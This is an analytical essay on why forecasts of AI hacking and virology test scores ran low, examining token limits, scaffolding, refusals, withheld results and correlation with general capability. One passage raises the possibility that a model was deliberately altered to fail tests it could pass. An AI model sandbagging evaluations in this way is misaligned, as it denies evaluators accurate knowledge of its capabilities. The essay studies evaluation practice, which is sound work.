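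In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, invited other teams to enter AI agents in two hacking contests. For the first, they chose 20 puzzles that they expected Palisade's existing agent to solve about half of. It solved 14, and four of the seven agents entered solved 19. The best result was therefore about 45 percentage points above what they expected. About 20 of those points came from Palisade's agent doing better than expected, and the other 25 came from agents that beat it. Some teams may have used stronger models, so pushing models harder may not explain all 25 points.

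Effort seemed to make little difference among the four teams that solved 19 puzzles, because the puzzles were too easy to separate the best agents. One team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another 17. A third used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with instructions for solving hacking puzzles. A week later, in a contest with 62 harder challenges, the 500-hour agent solved 20, Claude Code solved five and Palisade's older agent solved two. Petrov and Volkov explain that their own agents weren't built to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

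The harder contest shows how weak testing can make a forecast look too high. A forecast that the best agent would solve 30% of the challenges would have been nearly right, since the best agent solved 20 of 62, or 32%. If the team with the 500-hour agent had not entered, the best score would have been 8%, and the same forecast would have looked 22 points too high.

### AISI's token limit

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so it can compare hacking horizons over time. In May 2026 it added that, without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. Cost is a smaller obstacle to longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular, reports that with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost under $60.

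AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates 80% horizons at both limits, using a statistical method that allows for runs that end when the tokens run out:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Best current models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings (log₂(14/2)). At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February, that is about 13 months of progress. A forecast that used the 2.5-million-token horizon to estimate what an attacker with 50 million tokens could do would therefore start about a year behind. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours.

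A fixed limit mostly cuts off long tasks, since the tokens a model needs rise with the time the task takes a person. AISI fits this relationship as

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. If running out of tokens were the only thing stopping the models, 20 times as many tokens would make the horizon at least 20 times as long. It became about seven times as long, so the models must also have failed at some tasks for lack of skill.

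A forecaster can't correct for the limit by adding a fixed number of months, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same held for the February trend, its doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9. This change, due entirely to the testing budget, would be proportionally almost as large as AISI's revision from eight months to 4.7.

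The token limit can also affect whether a model reaches a capability threshold. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to reach the threshold. A low limit can also make a correct forecast look too early. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, a correct forecast that some model would finish the attack in April 2026 would have looked wrong. AISI still kept the 2.5-million-token limit, with five attempts per task, when it compared open and closed models in July.

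### A puzzle game with two scores

Tests of general capability have the same problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model with two kinds of software around it:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software using OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
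| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The alternative also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so strong elicitation doesn't have to cost more.

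In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra support the main claim that these settings raise scores.

Many people then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the 7.8% came from the standard software. When both models use the standard software, the gain is 55 points rather than 92. The other 37 points, about 40% of the apparent gain, come from changing GPT-6 Astra's software.

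ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the alternative to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A forecast of 60% for GPT-6 Astra would have been nearly exact on one measure and 40 points too low on the other, so a question writer needs to specify in advance which one counts.

### Are hazard tests different?

Hacking tests aren't unusual in responding to extra computing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models more tokens than testers normally allow on five general tests:

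| Test | Usual limit | New limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

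The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems. All ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at the new limit, so the pattern is not unique to the hacking tasks. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because testers already allow large budgets on them. A forecaster who extends a trend from a test with a tight limit runs a greater risk of error, whether the test measures hacking or mathematics.

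Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work. A model writing a program to break into a computer can run it, see whether it works, and try again. A model answering a written question about a failed virus experiment can't run the experiment, so biology scores may depend less on computing budgets. But Humanity's Last Exam also consists of written questions, and extra computing raised scores on it by 8.3 points even when McFadyen and colleagues gave the models no feedback. They didn't include a test of dangerous biology, so the size of the effect on the virology forecasts is unknown.

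Refusals are a bigger difference between hazard tests and general ones. A model has no reason to refuse a mathematics problem, but it may decline to write an exploit. If a model can solve a share p of the tasks and refuses a share r of them, and the refusals have nothing to do with difficulty, its score will be

p × (1 − r)

A model able to solve 82% of Cybench that refused a fifth of the tasks would score 66%, the score Pimpale and colleagues forecast. Refusals could therefore hide a forecasting error as large as theirs. How much refusals lowered Cybench scores in 2024 or 2025 is unknown. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also raises the possibility that somebody has deliberately altered a model to fail a test it could pass, and recommends thorough elicitation as a way to check.

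Companies may also withhold hazard results. A withheld score can only make the best published score too low, and so make forecasts look too high. Withholding therefore can't explain why the Cybench result was 20 points above the survey's median forecast, and if a company had a better score it didn't publish, the forecast was even further off. But respondents may have forecast lower scores because they expected companies to keep results secret, an expectation Epoch AI thinks was exaggerated.

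Fewer outsiders compete to raise hazard scores than general capability scores. SWE-bench has a public leaderboard, while AISI and Irregular keep many of their hacking tasks private, so nobody else can show that a better scaffold would have solved them. Public contests don't necessarily attract the people with the best tools either. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build AI for offensive security to theirs, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, although one they hadn't invited joined. Developers don't always try hard to raise their own models' scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, says the company ran its hacking tests with software it had not tuned for cybersecurity, and that stronger software could raise the scores substantially.

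### How much of the Cybench error could this explain?

The survey's Cybench forecast was 1.03 too low in log-odds, and the outdated starting score accounts for about 0.4 of that. Better elicitation during 2025 could account for all of the remaining 0.6. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best scaffolds to add 1.74 in log-odds on SWE-bench by January 2026 but only 0.46 on Cybench. If Cybench had caught up completely, their forecast would have been

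ln(0.55 / 0.45) + 1.74 = 1.94, which is the log-odds of 87%

The actual result on Cybench was 82%, and a gain about three-quarters the size of the one on SWE-bench would have been enough to reach it. This only shows what was possible, because hacking contests may offer less room for better scaffolds to help than software repositories do. The contribution from scaffolds could be close to zero.

Harder testing seems likely to explain some of the error, though. AISI found that models released in November 2025 made better use of large token budgets than earlier ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, which set the Cybench record, came out that month. But harder testing probably doesn't explain all of the error. AISI's hacking horizons grew quickly over the same period even with a low token limit and a simple scaffold, so the models must have been improving quickly too.

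Even a complete set of retests might not give a single answer. For example, an old model might score 35% with a small testing budget and 45% with a large one, while a new model scores 60% and 82%. If the old model was originally tested with the small budget and the new one with the large budget, the best published score rises 47 points, from 35% to 82%. Retesting the old model with the large budget suggests that elicitation contributed 10 of those points, while retesting the new model with the small budget suggests 22. Both figures are correct, because the new model is also better at using a large budget.

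### Why the cyber horizon error is different

Elicitation explains much less of why the hacking horizons AISI measured in April 2026 were above the trend. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded it with the same 2.5-million-token limit that AISI had applied to earlier models. In the formula for a forecast's error, e was therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the error came from underestimating how much the models would improve.

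However, a fixed token limit favors models that use fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, with one of the largest reductions on hacking tasks. Some of the April jump could therefore have come from newer models solving tasks within the 2.5 million token limit when older models needed more tokens to solve the same tasks. If that were the main reason, raising the limit would help the older models catch up and flatten the trend, but AISI found that raising it made the trend steeper.

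## Are these many errors, or one error counted many times?

Most forecasts of hazard test results in 2025 and 2026 were too low. These errors are good evidence of a general bias if separate groups misjudged separate developments, but they may be evidence of only one mistake if the groups all failed to expect the same advance in AI.

These errors may all be one mistake. If a model's hazard scores depend mostly on its general ability, anyone who underestimates general progress will also underestimate hazards, however much they know about viruses or hacking.

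### One ability behind many tests

Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how far test scores move together. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they look for the weighted sum

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

that varies most from model to model. Here each z is a rescaled score, and the squares of the weights w add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Since each test contributes a variance of 1, the component's share of the total is its own variance divided by n, the number of tests.

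Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied the method to 96 configurations of recent models on twelve tests, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance (9.53 out of 12). In random data of the same shape, its variance would rarely exceed 1.79. Ruan and colleagues had earlier found around 80%, as cited by Pimpale and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds only about half, using more recent tests and estimates for the many missing scores.

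Some of the rest is real variation. Epoch AI's second component picks out Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar specialisation, although a single number for each model still predicted most scores well. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), every pair of tests is positively correlated, but the correlation between one coding test and one hard knowledge test is only 0.04. A forecaster could therefore be right about hacking and wrong about virology.

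Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be training many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Under the first explanation, errors in forecasting general progress carry over to every hazard. Under the second, they carry over only where developers train skills close to those the hazard requires. Coding help sells well, so hacking ability would probably improve under either explanation. Few customers need help with a failed virus experiment, so that skill might not improve under the second.

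AI models seem to have become better at hacking without special effort. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model's cyber skills, which came from better coding, reasoning and autonomy. AISI was more careful about GPT-5.5, writing that further gains could follow quickly if cyber skill is a by-product of general progress, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder left out the "if" and presented the by-product explanation as AISI's view.

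### How closely do hazard scores follow general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the first principal component of the models' results on twelve ordinary tests. That component explained 70.8% of the variance in the results. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

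| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these figures as negative because they score a model as safer when it knows less. The correlations are high even compared with those between ordinary tests, which averaged 0.675. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815.

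But WMDP measures knowledge, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that a model that knows about cybersecurity cannot necessarily attack or defend systems. The link with general ability may also be weaker for behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests of how safely AI agents act, found a median correlation of only 0.22 between the tests and no sign of a common safety factor. Those tests partly measure whether an agent will do harm, whereas most hazard forecasts are about whether it can.

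### Scores can move together when errors don't

A high correlation between two tests doesn't prove that forecasters will make the same error on both. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged three to fifteen, because both increase with age. Someone who underestimates how much a child will grow next year won't necessarily underestimate how many words the child will learn.

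AI models differ in age and size in much the same way. Suppose two test scores both depend on a model's size and release date, which contribute a variance V, and each score also has its own independent variation with variance s². The correlation between them is

r = V / (V + s²)

Two scores whose departures from trend are unrelated would still have an r of 0.875, the same as the WMDP biology figure, if V were seven times s². V was probably large in Ren's data, because the models ranged from half a billion to at least 70 billion parameters. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, and 0.68 between tests from different categories, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures.

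Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each score what the model's release date would predict. The leading factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of that fall is very uncertain (95% interval −5 to 33 points). Most of the common factor seems to remain, which is some reason to expect related errors. But Zhu's twelve tests didn't include a hazard test, and in the AI 2025 survey the same people overestimated coding scores and underestimated hacking scores.

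### How many separate misses are there?

These are the main hazard forecasts that have resolved, grouped by what happened:

| Made | Forecasters | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 survey, 345 answers | Cybench score, end of 2025 | Too low |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, by formula | Cybench score, January 2026 | Too low |
| April 2025 | Dean, for *AI 2027* | Cybench score, December 2025 | Slightly too low |
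| Winter 2024–25 | 46 biology experts and 22 superforecasters | Date AI matches a virology team | At least five years late |
| Before September 2026 | AISI | Whether a 2026 model solves Zero Energy | Too pessimistic, but the network was easier than planned |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 survey | OpenAI's risk levels in 2025 | Three events given 30–65% happened, one by a disputed ruling |
| Before the trial's results | 77 forecasters | Novices finishing laboratory tasks with AI | Too high |
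| Before 2025 | Metaculus | $1 billion disaster from an AI cyberattack | None happened |
| By July 2026 | 67 people, for RAND | Disruptive state cyberattack using AI | None happened |

The three Cybench forecasts are not independent, because all three are scored against the same record, set by Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had released that model two months later, all three forecasts would have been compared with a lower score. The five underestimates of test results (three on Cybench, one on virology and one on Zero Energy) therefore come from only three outcomes.

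If unbiased forecasters were equally likely to miss in either direction, the chance of a run of underestimates would be

Five independent outcomes: (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%  
Three independent outcomes: (1/2)³ = 12.5%

With the novice trial included, three of the four outcomes were underestimated, and unbiased forecasters would have a 31% chance of underestimating at least three. This count ignores the size of the errors. The virology forecast was so late that chance is a poor explanation for it, but one panel's very large miss is weak evidence of how other people forecast hacking.

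Even the three outcomes may share causes. Models that reason at length arrived in late 2024, shortly before the Cybench and virology results, and AISI's faster cyber trend also begins with them. Forecasters could have allowed for this, because both winter surveys were still open after o1's release and o3's announcement. They had heard of the new models but underestimated their effects.

AISI's error about Zero Energy needs another explanation, since reasoning models were familiar by 2026. The badly configured router may be enough to explain it. If not, the cause is probably the fast growth in cyber skills that began with Mythos Preview in April. The forecasters were also largely different people: readers of an AI newsletter, biologists and government testers. The case for a shared bias therefore depends on two or three separate surprises.

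The general record has the same problem, because several groups of forecasters failed to anticipate a single result, Minerva's MATH score in 2022. But Minerva came two years before reasoning models, so those models can't explain the miss. General forecasters therefore underestimated at least two different advances, which makes the evidence of bias stronger for them than for hazard forecasters.

### Who chose the questions?

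The organisers of a survey decide which tests to ask about, and they usually want tests that models haven't yet mastered. Epoch AI suspects that a test attracts attention partly because the best models do badly on it. This affects how large the errors look. If a model gains 1.1 in log-odds, its score rises

from 5% to 14%  
from 50% to 75%  
from 90% to 96%

A forecaster who expected no progress would miss by 25 points on the middle test and six points on the easiest one, despite making the same mistake on both. The largest misses therefore occur on tests with middling scores, and a survey that replaces each test as models master it will always include many such tests.

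A test's ceiling can also reverse the direction of an error. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of real software through 898 known flaws, but its makers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of those flaws allow this. A forecast of 80% would be an overestimate however capable the models became. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one percentage point separates the top five models on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. If they are all near the highest possible score, that test can no longer show whether forecasters are underestimating progress. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

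Forecasts can also resolve selectively. Of the thirteen capabilities that the biology experts gave dates for, only the one or two early arrivals can be scored so far. Suppose the experts were unbiased and each capability had an independent 10% chance of arriving by 2026. The chance of seeing at least two by then would be

1 − 0.9¹³ − 13 × 0.1 × 0.9¹² ≈ 38%

So two early arrivals among thirteen would not be surprising. The virology result is harder to attribute to chance because it came within months, when the probability should have been much smaller than 10%. It also made the news, while the institute has published no results for the other eleven capabilities. In contrast, its report on the 2022 tournament scored all 38 resolved questions, including those where participants expected too much progress in climate technology.

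### One year ahead or ten?

Hypermind's forecasters were three years late on MATH, and the AI 2025 respondents were about eleven months late on Cybench. That doesn't mean people forecast hacking better, because the MATH forecasts looked much further ahead. Dividing the wait that forecasters expected by the actual wait makes the errors easier to compare:

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
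|---|---|---|---|
| MATH at about 50%, made in 2021 | 46 months | 10 months | 4.6 |
| Olympiad gold, 2022 superforecasters | 13 years | 3 years | 4.3 |
| Cybench at 82%, AI 2025 survey | 23 months | 12 months | 1.9 |
| Virology result, expert survey | About 6 years or more | At most 4 months | At least 18 |

The two hazard forecasts have the lowest and highest ratios. The virology ratio is extreme partly because dividing any forecast of several years by a few months gives a large number. Still, the ratios don't suggest that hazard forecasts are consistently better or worse than general ones.

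### Would it have been better to extend the trend?

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly and steadily. Predicting no change does well on such questions.

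The median of people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

On hazard questions, the best rule depends on the target:

| Target | No change | Continue the trend | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
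| AI matches virology team | Never | Spring 2025, with scores not yet public | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices succeeding with AI | 12% | No earlier trial | 27% | 5.2% |
| Disruptive state cyberattack | 0% | No trend to extend | 4% | None |

For the novices, "no change" means that AI makes no difference, so the 12% is what the forecasters expected from people with only the internet. Predicting "no change" would have missed by about 7 points instead of 22. That rule is useless for test scores, where progress has been fast, but hard to beat for practical effects and rare attacks.

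Continuing the trend would have made the virology forecasts much more accurate if earlier models' scores had been available, but the Cybench forecast only four points more accurate. It would also have failed in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

The rule also requires someone to choose where the trend begins. This choice is partly why AISI's two estimates of the cyber doubling time differed so much. A critic who chooses the starting date after seeing the results can nearly always find a trend line that would have beaten the forecasters.

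### What would settle the question?

In a fair comparison, the same people would forecast scores on pairs of tests, one for hazards and one for general capabilities. The two tests in each pair would have similar starting scores, ceilings, testing budgets and forecast lengths. The organisers should choose the pairs by a published rule, fix their trend line before the results come in, and report every question, including those still open. Test scores, company announcements and practical effects need separate comparisons.

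The number of pairs depends on how much the errors vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference d between hazard and general errors, researchers need about

n = 7.8 × (s/d)²

independent pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The errors on the five AI 2025 tests had a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log-odds, which makes s about 0.85 if the two errors in a pair are unrelated. Detecting a difference of 0.5, roughly half the Cybench error, would take 23 pairs. The AI 2025 survey had one hazard test.

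Asking 23 pairs of questions in one year wouldn't be enough, because a single new model could affect many of them together. If k differences have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty pairs that resolve on the same day are worth about three, and a thousand would be worth barely more. At that rate a yearly survey would need about eight years. If the correlation is only 0.1, three years would do.

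The tournament gives little support for the shortcut of finding people who are accurate on general questions and trusting their views on hazards. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, and the next large group of questions won't resolve until 2030.
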